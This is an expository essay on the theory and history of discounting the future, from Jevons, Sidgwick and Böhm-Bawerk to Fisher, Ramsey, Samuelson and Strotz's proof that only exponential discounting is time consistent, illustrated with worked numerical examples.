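# Exponential and hyperbolic discounting, and whether a rational agent should discount the future at all

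## What it means to discount the future

To discount the future is to give a later good less weight than the same good now. Most people do it with money, preferring $100 today to $100 next year. Governments do it when they decide whether the benefits of a railway or a vaccination programme, spread over decades, justify paying for it now. Since the 1930s, economic theory has mostly assumed *exponential* discounting, in which each year of delay reduces a good's value by the same proportion. In experiments, people and pigeons tend to behave more like *hyperbolic* discounters, for whom that proportion is large at first and shrinks as the delay gets longer. Many philosophers and a fair number of economists think that a rational person would care about a pleasure or a pain equally whenever it came.

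The choice of rate matters a great deal over long delays. In *Discounting future health*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves works out how a discount rate of 5 per cent a year affects medical decisions. A health benefit ten years away counts for about 60 per cent of the same benefit today, and one twenty years away for 37 per cent. If someone dies today and loses sixty healthy years, an analyst using that rate counts the loss as only nineteen years.

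### The discount function and its usual shapes

The theory of discounting deals in *utility*, the economist's measure of how much a person gets out of what she consumes or does at a given time. In the standard model she compares two courses of action by taking the utility that each would bring her in every future period, multiplying it by a weight, and adding up:

U = D(0)u₀ + D(1)u₁ + D(2)u₂ + …

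Here u₀ is her utility now, u₁ her utility one period from now, and so on. The *discount function* D(t) is the weight she gives now to utility that arrives after a delay t. By convention D(0) = 1, so present utility counts in full. If D(10) = 0.35, a unit of utility ten weeks away matters to her as much as 0.35 of a unit now. Adding the periods up is already a substantial assumption. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that it means her choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight cannot depend on which one she went to yesterday.

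The *discount factor* for a period is the ratio D(t+1)/D(t), the share of a good's weight that remains when the good is delayed by one more period. The *discount rate* is the proportional speed at which D falls at a given delay, or −D′(t)/D(t), where D′ is the slope of the discount function. The faster this proportional fall, the higher the rate and the lower the factor. A factor of 0.9 per week corresponds to a rate of roughly 10 per cent a week. The exact figure depends on the convention, but the choice of convention does not affect the philosophical arguments. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) takes minus the natural logarithm of the factor, which gives 10.5 per cent, while Frederick and colleagues set the factor equal to 1/(1 + rate), which gives 11.1 per cent.

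**Exponential discounting** uses D(t) = δᵗ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each additional period of delay multiplies the weight by δ, so the discount rate is constant. This is compound interest in reverse. If δ = 1, the agent does not discount at all, so temporal indifference is a limiting case of exponential discounting.

**Hyperbolic discounting** typically uses D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number that sets the steepness. The discount rate is k/(1 + kt), which starts at k, falls to half of k at a delay of 1/k, and approaches zero as the delay grows. Frederick and colleagues credit this formula to the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur, writing in the 1980s. Economists often use "hyperbolic" more loosely, for any discount function whose rate falls as the delay grows.

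**Quasi-hyperbolic discounting** uses D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later period, with β below 1. Anything delayed is multiplied once by β and otherwise discounted exponentially. Eric Rasmusen's *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (2008) illustrates this with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.96 per year. The weights are then 1, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71, so the first year of delay removes 23 per cent of the value and each later year removes 4 per cent of what remains. According to Ericson and Laibson's *Intertemporal Choice* (2018), Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak first used the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the utility of the next. Behavioural economists later applied it to choices within one person's life. They like it because it captures the extra weight people give to the present and is almost as easy to work with as exponential discounting.

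### $100, or $110 a week later

Suppose someone can have $100 on a certain date or $110 a week later, and assume for now that each dollar gives her one unit of utility. Waiting is worth it if and only if her discount factor for that week is above 100/110, or about 0.909.

An exponential discounter with a weekly factor of 0.9 values $110 in a week at 0.9 × $110 = $99 today, so she prefers $100 today. Delaying both payments by ten weeks shrinks both values in the same proportion, so she still prefers the $100, as she would if both were delayed by any other length of time.

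A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per week changes her preference as both payments move further into the future. When the $100 is available at once, the $110 is worth only 110/1.2 = 91.7 to her, so she prefers the $100, and more strongly than the exponential discounter does. When the $100 is ten weeks away, she values it at 100/3 = 33.3 and the $110 at 110/3.2 = 34.4, so she would rather wait. Her discount factor for the extra week rises from 0.833 to 0.938 over this range. It reaches 0.909, where she is indifferent between the two payments, when the $100 is five weeks away. The table gives the present value of the $100 and then of the $110. Its last column adds a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.8 and a weekly δ of 0.96.

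| Weeks until the $100 | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 or 99 | 100 or 91.7 | 100 or 84.5 |
| 1 | 90 or 89.1 | 83.3 or 78.6 | 76.8 or 81.1 |
| 5 | 59.0 or 58.5 | 50 or 50 | 65.2 or 68.9 |
| 10 | 34.9 or 34.5 | 33.3 or 34.4 | 53.2 or 56.2 |

Asked ten weeks ahead, the hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the $110, but once the $100 is less than five weeks away, she prefers that instead. This is a *preference reversal*, a change of preference between two dated rewards caused only by the passage of time. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter also reverses, but only when the $100 becomes immediate. If either of them foresees the change, she has a reason to restrict her later choices in advance, which the exponential discounter never has.

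Rasmusen warns against interpreting all this as a matter of impatience. In the example, the exponential discounter is the one who never waits. She gives something a year away a weight of 0.9 to the power 52, about 0.4 per cent, while the hyperbolic discounter gives it nearly 9 per cent. The hyperbolic discounter gives the future less weight at delays of up to eleven weeks and more weight from twelve weeks on, so neither is clearly the more patient person. The hyperbolic discounter differs in that her rate for a particular week goes up as that week approaches.

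That last claim assumes that she applies the same discount function each week, counting delays from the current date. Someone could instead tie her rates to calendar dates. Rasmusen imagines planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter and discounting her consumption at 10 per cent a year up to 2015 and 5 per cent afterwards, because he expects her to become less impatient. His rate falls with delay, yet he never reverses, since the rate for 2015 to 2016 is 5 per cent whether he draws up the plan in 2008 or in 2014. The distinction matters for interpreting experiments. Frederick and colleagues note that the studies usually cited for reversals asked people to make both choices at one time (say, $100 now or $110 tomorrow, and $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31). The researchers inferred, without testing them again, that the same people would change their minds a month later.

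### Money and utility

Treating a dollar as a unit of utility made the arithmetic easy, but it is wrong, and much of the dispute over discounting comes from forgetting this. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey explained why in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Suppose a man can borrow and lend at an interest rate r. Then an extra £1 now and an extra £(1 + r) in a year must please him equally, because he can always exchange one for the other. His discount rate for *money* is therefore r, however patient or impatient he is. His discount rate for *utility* may be different, since an extra pound may add more or less to his utility next year than it does today.

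Ramsey's reasoning implies that taking the $100 now instead of $110 in a week does not reveal a person's discount function for utility. Ten per cent a week compounds to about 14,000 per cent a year, far more than a credit card charges. A person who wants to spend $100 tonight can charge it to a card at 25 per cent a year, owe about fifty cents of interest when the $110 arrives, and keep the other $9.50. She should therefore choose the $110, however impatient she is for pleasure. If she takes the $100 anyway, she may be unable to borrow, may doubt that the later payment will come, or may not have thought of it as a borrowing problem.

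People can receive money on one day and enjoy what it buys on another. In Ericson and Laibson's example, someone with plenty of cash for the weekend will feel the same pleasures and pains whether an expected pay cheque arrives on Friday or Monday. Cohen and colleagues add that only a person who could not borrow or save, or who had no foresight, would consume each payment on the day it arrived. An ideal experiment would offer a choice between one unit of utility now and two in a week, but experimenters cannot hand out utility, so they mostly hand out money. Of the 222 empirical papers that Cohen and colleagues found in a 2014 search, more than 60 per cent relied on choices between earlier and later sums of money.

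The same confusion has divided economists and philosophers. In *Discounting the Future*, which concerns public decisions such as whether to limit greenhouse gases, Broome (1994) observed that economists generally mean discounting *commodities*, the sort of thing that people buy and sell. Philosophers take them to mean discounting people's *well-being*, and are appalled. There can be sound reasons to discount wine, labour and concrete that do not apply to well-being, and a person can consistently discount commodities while refusing to discount well-being. Broome thought that most of the disagreement would disappear if each side understood what the other meant, though he added that economists do sometimes discount where they should not.

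### Delay, and what comes with it

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and reserve "time preference" for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Time discounting therefore covers a mix of reasons, most of which have nothing to do with time itself.

Growing wealth is one reason to discount future goods. In Greaves's example, an extra sack of rice does far more good for a family on the edge of starvation than for one with a full larder. If people in thirty years will be richer than people today, a sack of rice delivered then will do less good, so it makes sense to give it less weight now. The date matters here only as an indication of how much people will already have. In a society that expected to grow poorer, the same reasoning would give the later sack more weight.

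Risk works in a similar way. A treatment that depends on follow-up care from a certain hospital in twenty years may fail because the hospital has closed by then. Risk can be a reason to discount even well-being. Greaves explains that the *Stern Review* on climate change discounts future well-being by 0.1 per cent a year only because Nicholas Stern put the yearly chance of human extinction at about that level. He did not think a later person's happiness would matter less if that person existed.

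Ageing also gives people reason to discount future goods, since they may die before the goods arrive or no longer be able to enjoy them. Rasmusen suggests that he might discount his own consumption at 3 per cent now but at 15 per cent for 2058, when he expects to be senile.

Investment returns are another reason to discount. A hammer today is better than a hammer in ten years because its owner can spend the ten years making things with it, including more hammers. Valuing later money or resources less for this reason is called *instrumental discounting*, and it applies to anything that helps a person get more of what she wants. Greaves extends it to health, since a healthy worker produces more and those products can be used in further production. Inflation is a separate reason to discount cash, but it gives no reason to discount goods such as rice.

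*Pure time preference* is caring less about a good only because it comes later. Imagine a choice between two equally bad and equally certain headaches, one next month and one next year. The sufferer will be in the same condition on both days, and neither headache will affect anything else in her life. If she would accept a slightly worse headache to have it next year, and the date is her only reason, she has a pure time preference. Ordinary choices almost never isolate the date like this, so we can tell little from someone's behaviour about how much of her discount rate is pure time preference. The opposing view, *temporal neutrality*, is that when a good occurs does not in itself affect how much it matters.

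### Three questions

Discounting at a constant rate, called exponential discounting, protects a person from preference reversals. Economists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no other form of discounting does. But experimenters have found that people's choices often fit a falling rate better. It is still disputed whether these people are making a mistake and, if so, which principle of reason they violate. Even if discounting should be exponential, the rate would still be undecided, since a constant rate can be zero.

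Perhaps people and institutions discount later resources only because earlier ones can earn a return in the meantime. In that case, a discount rate mainly reflects markets and opportunities, and a rational agent could discount money heavily even if its utility function contained no preference for the present. If people's discount rates are too high to be explained by returns, or if people also discount where nobody can invest anything, something else must explain the remaining discounting.

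Rasmusen separates the question of whether the rate of pure time preference should be zero from the question of whether hyperbolic discounting is rational. He reports that most economists accept that an individual may favour the present, while most moral philosophers do not. Broome expected many economists to side with the philosophers. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Rasmusen had in mind a person planning her own life and Broome a government making decisions for others, some of them not yet born, and the right answer may differ between the two cases.

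## 1871 to 1930: economists separate impatience from interest

Most of the economists who first developed theories of discounting thought pure time preference was a mistake. They still had to explain why lenders charge interest and why sensible borrowers agree to pay it. People may pay interest because they make this mistake, or something other than impatience may keep interest rates above zero.

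### Jevons's rule

The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the force of a pleasure or pain varies with its "propinquity or remoteness" (Callender, *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, 2021). The English economist William Stanley Jevons turned this idea into a formula in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871).

Suppose a household has a stock of food to last several days. Let v be the marginal utility of food on a given day, meaning the utility of the last bit eaten. The more the household eats that day, the lower v is. If future pleasures count the same as present ones, the household does best by making v equal on every day, since otherwise it could gain by moving a little food from a day when v is low to a day when v is high. Jevons then made two adjustments. He multiplied each day's v by p, the probability that the food will still be good, and by q, the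 fraction of its force that a pleasure keeps when someone looks forward to it from a distance. People tend to spread their stock so that

v₁p₁q₁ = v₂p₂q₂ = … = vₙpₙqₙ

Jevons's q is what economists now call the discount function. He left its values undetermined and proposed no shape for it, so the choice between exponential and hyperbolic discounting did not yet arise.

Suppose a household has 100 ounces of rice to eat over two days, with no risk of spoilage, and doubling a ration halves the utility of its last ounce. If q is 1 for both days, the household eats 50 ounces each day. If q is 1 for today but 0.8 for tomorrow, it eats 55.6 ounces today and leaves 44.4 for tomorrow.

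Jevons thought that p belonged in a rational plan and q did not. He illustrated p with a ship that is short of food on a voyage of at least ten days and at most thirty. Dividing the food into thirty equal rations would mean certain hunger in the first ten days, for the sake of days the crew may not spend at sea. Dividing it into ten would almost certainly mean starvation afterwards. The captain should serve equal rations for ten days, then reduce them as the probability that the ship is still at sea falls. Under the assumption in the rice example, a day on which the ship has an even chance of still being at sea gets half a full ration. The captain sets aside less for day 25 than for day 5 without caring any less about hunger on day 25.

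Jevons wrote that a being of "perfect good sense and foresight" would have a q of 1 for every date, but that no human mind works like this. He reasoned that only such a being would get the greatest total benefit from life. The household that discounts does get slightly less utility from its rice if we add up the two days without weights. But a person with q below 1 declines to add them up that way, so the argument will only persuade someone who already accepts that we should maximise the unweighted total.

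Jevons also defined q as the ratio between the pleasure of anticipation that someone feels now and the later pleasure that she anticipates. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889), objected that this confuses estimating a future pleasure with enjoying the anticipation of it. A person planning a trip to Italy may enjoy looking forward to it, but her estimate of how much she will enjoy the trip is not itself a pleasure. If he is right, a faint feeling of anticipation today is no reason to think that the trip matters less.

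### Sidgwick and Pigou

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874; seventh edition 1907), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick took it to be self-evident that a person should have equal concern for all parts of her conscious life. He held that the mere fact that one experience comes before another is no reason to care about it more. Like Jevons, he made an exception for risk, allowing that she may prefer a present good because it is more certain. He also allowed that a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if she will be better able to enjoy it then. Jevons was describing how to get the most out of a stock of goods, while Sidgwick was stating what it is reasonable to care about, which is closer to what philosophers later argued over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, utilitarians down to Derek Parfit and Peter Singer acknowledged the book as a vital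 source for their arguments.

Callender describes a change over this period in what kind of mistake economists took discounting to be. At first, most treated impatience as a flaw of character and thought it especially strong among the labouring classes, and Jevons thought the same of the Irish. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the next generation, called it "reckless" to spend money on a drinking bout instead of a new coat. Later writers blamed errors in thinking more than character. Arthur Pigou, Marshall's successor at Cambridge, attributed impatience to a faulty "telescopic faculty", which makes people see distant pleasures as smaller than they will turn out to be, much as they would misjudge the size of a distant house.

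In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou argued that the state should give the future some protection against "our irrational discounting and … our preference for ourselves over our descendants", for instance by passing laws to conserve exhaustible natural resources. These are two separate tendencies. A man who saves too little for his own old age harms himself, whereas a generation that burns all the coal harms other people. Seeing the future more clearly might lead the man to save more, but it would not change the behavior of a generation that already understands the harm and does not mind.

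Pigou's telescope metaphor doesn't cover every case within one life either. Someone may know exactly how bad next year's headache will be and still choose it over a slightly milder one next month. If she has misjudged nothing, Pigou has not said what is wrong with her choice. Sidgwick's principle rules it out, but only for someone who finds that principle self-evident.

### Böhm-Bawerk's three causes of interest

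Böhm-Bawerk agreed with Jevons and Sidgwick that reason gives no grounds for favoring present experiences over future ones. He wrote that what we will experience in a year has "equal claims" to what we experience today, because both belong to one continuous life. Yet he built his theory of interest on the observation that people usually value present goods above future goods of the same kind and number. He set ordinary risk aside because he wanted to explain interest in general, and a lender who doubts that she will be repaid asks for a premium only on that loan. He found three causes of the preference for present goods: one lies in people's economic circumstances, one is psychological and one is technical.

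The circumstances are how well people can meet their wants now and later. A peasant whose harvest has failed, or a young doctor still waiting for patients, values a shilling now above a shilling later because he expects to be better off by then. Böhm-Bawerk argued that people who expect to become poorer do not cancel this out, because they can save today's money for later. A clerk of fifty who earns £100 a year and expects to live on £30 at sixty will need money more later on. But because he can save it, money today is worth at least as much to him as money that arrives at sixty, and slightly more because he can use it in an emergency. The future good is worth more only when the present one will not keep. For example, a rich man who expected a long prison sentence would gladly give the price of a hundred luxurious meals today for ten in his cell.

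The psychological cause is that people underestimate their future wants. Böhm-Bawerk suggested that they imagine these wants incompletely and that they lack willpower, like the man who spends his whole salary on payday knowing he will regret it. His third reason was that life is short and uncertain. Anyone promised a cheque for £10,000 on his hundredth birthday would swap it for a very small sum today. Unlike the other two, this reason is an allowance for risk, like the ship captain's smaller rations, rather than a fault, and Jevons would have put it under p. Böhm-Bawerk thought it mattered little over short periods, since a healthy middle-aged man would not take a penny off £100 due next year to allow for the chance of dying first.

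The technical cause is that slower, more roundabout methods of production yield more. Böhm-Bawerk borrowed an example about people who each catch three fish a day with their bare hands. One of them borrows 90 fish and promises to return 180. He lives on the 90 for a month while he makes a boat and a net, and the next month he catches 900. After returning the 180, he has 720 left. He could accept these terms without being impatient, because the borrowed fish gave him time to make the boat and net. This is instrumental discounting, in the terms introduced above.

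Poor present circumstances and underestimation of the future combine to raise the value of present goods relative to future ones. If a good has a marginal utility of 100 now and 80 next year, and its owner underestimates the 80 by an eighth, he treats it as 70. The productivity of slow methods does not add to this combined effect. If circumstances and underestimation together give present goods an advantage of 30 per cent, and productivity alone would give them 25 per cent, Böhm-Bawerk put the total at 30 per cent, not 55. This is because the owner of some food can eat it now or live on it while he builds a boat, but he cannot do both. And if he undervalues next year's fish, he does so by the same proportion whichever method he uses to catch them.

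Böhm-Bawerk insisted that productivity could produce interest on its own. In his numerical example, a month's labour yields 100 units of product if people use it for immediate production, 200 if they wait a year, 280 if they wait two years, and so on. Labour available in 1888 has a year's start on labour available in 1889, so it can always supply more for any given later date. But the value of the labour depends on which date the producer chooses. If a unit of product were worth the same in every year, the producer would always do better to wait longer, and Böhm-Bawerk accepted that the best date would then lie in the extremely remote future. With no last date, labour from either year can yield as much as anyone likes, so the advantage of the earlier month is hard to define unless something makes later units less valuable.

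Böhm-Bawerk thought that productivity alone could make present goods worth more than later ones. If investment were productive enough, people would shift resources to the future until present goods became scarce, which would raise their value. If he meant that productivity is a fully independent cause, he seems to me only partly right, because it works here by changing people's circumstances.

The mechanism works without impatience, though. High returns lead people to invest, and investing makes them richer later than they are now. Fisher and Ramsey both arrived at versions of this mechanism.

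Joseph Schumpeter, who had studied under Böhm-Bawerk in Vienna, argued in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911) that interest comes from economic development and would disappear if development stopped. He imagined an economy that repeats itself year after year. Competition lowers the price of each product to what its maker pays for labour and land, leaving nothing to pay interest with. An entrepreneur who introduces a new product or a cheaper method earns a profit until rivals copy him, and he pays interest out of that profit to whoever lent him the means to start. Böhm-Bawerk, by contrast, expected interest even in an economy without development, because people would still underestimate the future.

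### Fisher's model of saving

The American economist Irving Fisher combined impatience and investment returns in a single theory, whose final form appeared in *The Theory of Interest* (1930). The simplest version of the theory has one person, two years and a market where she can borrow or lend any amount at the same interest rate.

Suppose she has wealth of 100, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and her utility in each year is the logarithm of what she consumes. Her marginal utility is then 1 divided by her consumption. If she consumes c₀ this year and c₁ next year, she must satisfy

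c₀ + c₁/1.05 = 100

since each dollar that she saves becomes $1.05. She has found her best plan when she can't gain by moving another dollar from one year to the other. A dollar spent now gives her 1/c₀. The same dollar saved gives her 1.05/c₁ next year, to which she now attaches the weight D(1). Setting these equal gives c₁ = 1.05 × D(1) × c₀.

With no pure time preference, D(1) = 1, so she consumes 50 this year and 52.5 next year. With a pure time preference of 5 per cent, D(1) = 1/1.05, so she consumes 51.2 in both years. The table also includes a more impatient person. Its last column gives the most each person would pay today for one more dollar next year, which is D(1) × c₀/c₁.

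| Pure time preference | Consumption this year | Consumption next year | Value today of a further dollar next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 52.5 | 95 cents |
| 5% | 51.2 | 51.2 | 95 cents |
| 10% | 52.4 | 50 | 95 cents |

All three discount money at 5 per cent. The person with no time preference does so because she will be richer next year, when a dollar will add less to her utility. The one with a 5 per cent time preference will be no richer, and discounts the dollar only because it comes later. An economist could not tell them apart by offering them choices between sums of money. He would have to watch how their consumption changed over time and know how quickly their marginal utility falls.

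Someone with a credit card should wait for the larger payment, and the same goes for investment. At 5 per cent interest, a winemaker who can sell her grapes for $100 now or turn them into wine that will sell for $110 next year should make the wine, however impatient she is.

None of this holds if she can't borrow. Suppose her wealth of $100 consists of $20 today and $84 next year, worth $80 now. With no time preference, she would like to borrow $30 and consume $50 this year and $52.50 next year, as before. Without a loan, she has to live on $20 this year and $84 next year. A further dollar next year is then worth only 20/84 of a dollar today, or 24 cents. Judging by her choices about money, she discounts at 320 per cent a year, though she cares about both years equally. In the same position, the person with a 5 per cent time preference would value the dollar at 23 cents, so nearly all of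 the discounting comes from being short of cash.

A gap between the rates for borrowing and saving has a milder effect. If people borrow at 20 per cent and save at 2 per cent, a borrower values next year's dollar at 83 cents and a saver values it at 98. Someone who does neither may value it anywhere between those amounts. Her choices about money then depend partly on her time preference, but also on how short of money she is.

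Fisher mostly shared the view that impatience was a flaw. Callender points out that Fisher also allowed that poverty could cause impatience as well as result from it, since poverty exaggerates "the needs of the present" and so makes impatience "partly rational". Researchers still disagree about how much impatience makes people poor and how much poverty makes them impatient.

### Ramsey's savings problem

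In the 1928 article where he distinguished the discount rate for money from the rate for utility, Ramsey also asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that the nation lasts forever and that its population and tastes stay constant. He refused to discount its later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on weakness of imagination. Jevons had been concerned with people who give too little weight to their own future, but over the periods that interested Ramsey, most of the enjoyments belong to people who are not yet born.

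Without discounting, the total utility of almost any decent plan is infinite if the nation lasts for ever, and infinite totals can't be compared. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming that there is a highest rate of enjoyment that the nation could reach or approach, either because more capital would no longer raise its income or because people would have all they could use. He called this maximum *bliss*. Each year before bliss falls short of it, and if the nation saves enough, these shortfalls can add up to a finite total. The best plan is the one with the smallest total. A plan under which enjoyment levels off short of bliss has an infinite total shortfall, so it is infinitely worse than any plan with a finite one.

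From this he derived a rule for the amount to save each year:

saving × marginal utility of consumption = bliss − present utility

Ramsey's friend John Maynard Keynes supplied a proof without calculus. If a nation saving £z a year spends £1 more this year, it gains the marginal utility of £1 but needs an extra 1/z of a year to accumulate what it would have had. This delays its whole approach to bliss, so it loses 1/z of a year of bliss and gets an extra 1/z of a year at its present level of enjoyment. It should increase its spending until the gain equals this net loss, which gives Ramsey's rule.

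Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family on £500 a year. He assumed that spending £200 a year gives a utility of 3, that bliss is 8, and that the marginal utility of £1 at £200 is about 1/60. If the family spends £200 and saves £300, saving times marginal utility is 300/60 = 5, which equals the difference between 8 and 3. So it should save three fifths of its income. Ramsey conceded that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. He had made up the utility figures, and different figures would give a different amount. But a small sacrifice now brings forward every later step towards bliss, and without discounting, those later gains count in full however far off they are.

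The interest rate does not appear in the rule, so unless it is zero, it makes no difference to how much the nation should save out of a given income. Ramsey thought that population growth would justify saving even more. Inventions could justify saving more by creating new wants, or less by making income easier to earn later. He thought the most serious omission was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had saved.

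According to Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, few Cambridge economists of the 1930s found Ramsey's article convincing, and it was forgotten for about thirty-five years. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, argues that it contained the essence of later theories of how individuals save over their lives. Ramsey had applied his equations to a man with a limited life, who may save at first and later go through a period of what Ramsey called "splashing".

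### The Ramsey rule

Ramsey also worked out what happens if people do discount utility. He used a constant rate because he had assumed that successive generations share one system of preferences, and a rate that changed with distance from the present would contradict that. For example, if people in 1928 applied a higher rate to the first fifty years than to later ones, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher rate.

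What economists now call the Ramsey rule follows from his equation for this case. Suppose someone gives up a unit of consumption and invests it for a short time dt at a return r. She gets back 1 + r dt units. Let δ be her rate of pure time preference, so that she gives utility after dt a weight of 1 − δ dt. If her plan is already the best one, the exchange leaves her no better or worse off:

marginal utility now = (1 − δ dt) × (1 + r dt) × marginal utility after dt

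For very short periods this means that her marginal utility must fall at the proportional rate r − δ. Ramsey's equation has this form. Later economists restated it in terms of consumption. Let g be the growth rate of consumption, and let η be the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. Marginal utility then falls at the rate ηg. Setting ηg equal to r − δ gives

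r = δ + ηg

Here r is the return on investment, and along the best plan it is also the rate at which she discounts future consumption. The term δ covers impatience, and ηg covers the lower value of extra goods to someone who is already richer. (The δ in this rule is a rate. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula βδᵗ, the same letter stands for a discount factor.)

Logarithmic utility has η = 1. With r at 5 per cent, consumption should then grow at 5 per cent if δ is zero and stay level if δ is 5 per cent, as it did in Fisher's model. If δ exceeds r, consumption shrinks. Ramsey applied this to families who live for ever and discount at different rates, and found that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

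Under the rule, saving also depends strongly on δ. A nation that lives entirely on the returns from its capital, and has a constant η greater than 1, should save a share (r − δ)/(ηr) of its income. With η = 2 and a return of 5 per cent, it should save half its income if δ is zero and 30 per cent if δ is 2 per cent. When δ is zero, r cancels out and the share is 1/η.

In an economy without growth, g is zero and r equals δ. Böhm-Bawerk thought interest would survive in such an economy, which Schumpeter denied. The answer depends on whether people have any pure time preference, at least if they have not yet reached bliss. In a growing economy, r can be well above δ. Ramsey thought it might take centuries to accumulate enough capital to close the gap. Until then, interest would depend mainly on how productive the existing capital was, and might greatly exceed the rate needed to persuade savers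 to wait.

So an economist cannot infer δ from r alone. Suppose investments return 5 per cent and consumption grows at 2 per cent a year. Then δ is 3 per cent if η is 1, and 1 per cent if η is 2. If η is 2.5, δ is zero, and the whole 5 per cent comes from growth. Climate economists later disagreed about the values of δ and η.

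## 1937 to 1982: exponential discounting becomes the standard of rational choice

Ramsey discounted utility at a constant rate because he assumed that successive generations share one system of preferences. The American economist Paul Samuelson used a constant rate in 1937 because it was simple. By the 1980s economists had proofs connecting constant rates with consistent planning, and many had come to regard any other way of discounting as irrational.

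### Samuelson's simplifying assumption

Economists usually trace the modern model of discounting to Samuelson's article "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, points out that Samuelson was trying to measure utility and considered choices over time only as a means to that end. A shopper's choices show which baskets of goods she prefers, but not how much more utility one basket gives her than another. Samuelson thought economists could learn this from how she spreads her spending over time.

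Suppose she receives a sum of money at the start of a period and earns interest at rate r on what she has not spent. Prices and her tastes stay the same. She discounts future utility at constant rate π and chooses the plan with the greatest discounted total. As in Ramsey's equation, the marginal utility of her spending then falls at the proportional rate r − π. If π is zero and r is 5 per cent, marginal utility falls by about 5 per cent a year. So if she spends $100 a week at first and $200 a week fourteen years later, an extra dollar must add about half as much to her utility at $200 as at $100.

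The economist has to know π before he can use this method. To find it, Samuelson proposed looking for the interest rate r at which she would spend at a steady pace, because r and π are then equal. (This is why the person in Fisher's model who discounted at 5 per cent consumed the same in both years.) The method works only if there is a single π, which Samuelson assumed "for simplicity".

Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility. He also denied that his model had anything to do with welfare. According to Callender, he wrote that the idea of using such mathematics to influence ethical judgments of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists".

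Samuelson noticed that someone who discounts at a constant rate will make the same spending decisions whether she plans the whole period at the start or plans afresh at every moment. Fievet credits him with seeing, well before anyone proved it, that exponential discounting makes people time consistent. But Samuelson called the observation a "less important point" and did not ask whether other discount functions had the same property.

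### Strotz's theorem

Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider her plan will stick to it. He imagined someone who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a certain period and makes the plan she currently thinks is best. She can change the plan later. In the meantime she learns nothing new, and her tastes develop just as she foresaw.

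Suppose the household from Jevons's example, for which doubling a ration of rice halves the utility of the last ounce, now has 110 ounces to last three days. With this utility function, the best plan divides the rice in proportion to each day's discount weight. The table compares a hyperbolic discounter (k = 1 per day) with an exponential discounter (discount factor of a half).

| | Weights | Plan on day 1 (ounces) | New plan on day 2 for the remaining rice |
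|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 60, 30, 20 | 33.3, 16.7 |
| Exponential | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 62.9, 31.4, 15.7 | 31.4, 15.7 |

On day 1, the hyperbolic discounter gives day 2 one and a half times the weight of day 3. On day 2, she gives it twice the weight of day 3, so she eats 3.3 ounces that she had meant to save. The exponential discounter gives day 2 twice the weight of day 3 on both days, so she keeps to her plan.

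Strotz proved that this difference is general. Suppose first that she plans at time 0. As in Jevons's rule, the best plan makes

D(t) × marginal utility at t

the same for every date t. Now suppose that she reconsiders at a later date a. A date t is now only t − a away, so the best plan for what remains must make

D(t − a) × marginal utility at t

the same for every t from a onwards. If she is going to keep her old plan, the marginal utilities are the same in both expressions. Dividing the first by the second removes them, and leaves the requirement that D(t)/D(t − a) be the same number for every t from a onwards.

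We can find that number by looking at the date a itself. When t = a, the ratio is D(a)/D(0), and D(0) is 1, so the number is D(a). It follows that D(t) = D(a) × D(t − a) for every later date as well. Writing b for the remaining delay t − a gives

D(a + b) = D(a) × D(b)

She may reconsider at any time, so this has to hold for all delays a and b. Setting both to 1 gives D(2) = D(1)², adding another period gives D(3) = D(1)³, and so on. Half a period works too: D(½) × D(½) must equal D(1), so D(½) is the square root of D(1). The same reasoning covers every fraction, and if D has no sudden jumps, it covers every delay in between. Writing δ for D(1), we get

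D(t) = δᵗ

which is exponential discounting. Conversely, any function of this form satisfies the equation, since δ to the power a + b is δᵃ × δᵇ. That includes δ = 1, where she doesn't discount at all. It also includes values above 1, where she would rather have good things later.

The hyperbolic discounter who had to choose between $100 and $110, with k = 0.2 per week, fails the test. Her D(5) is 0.5 and her D(1) is 0.833. Their product is 0.417, but her D(6) is 0.455.

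Strotz expressed the condition in an equivalent form, as a constant proportional rate of fall. He also showed that the result holds even when utility at one date depends on consumption at other dates. Someone who dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row can still be time consistent. The current date must affect her calculations only by changing how far away everything is.

### Weights that depend on the calendar

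The theorem assumes that the weight on a future date depends only on how far away it is. Strotz illustrated what this leaves out with the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. He might care about that pleasure more than others because the day is near, or because it is his birthday. The first reason gets stronger as the day approaches, while the second stays the same.

Suppose someone gives utility at calendar date t the weight G(t). When she makes a plan in week 0, she compares utility in week 10 with utility in week 11 using the ratio of G(10) to G(11), and she uses the same ratio when week 10 arrives. She can't change the weeks that have passed, and the relative weights of the remaining weeks are the same as before, so the rest of her plan is still the best one available, whatever the shape of G.

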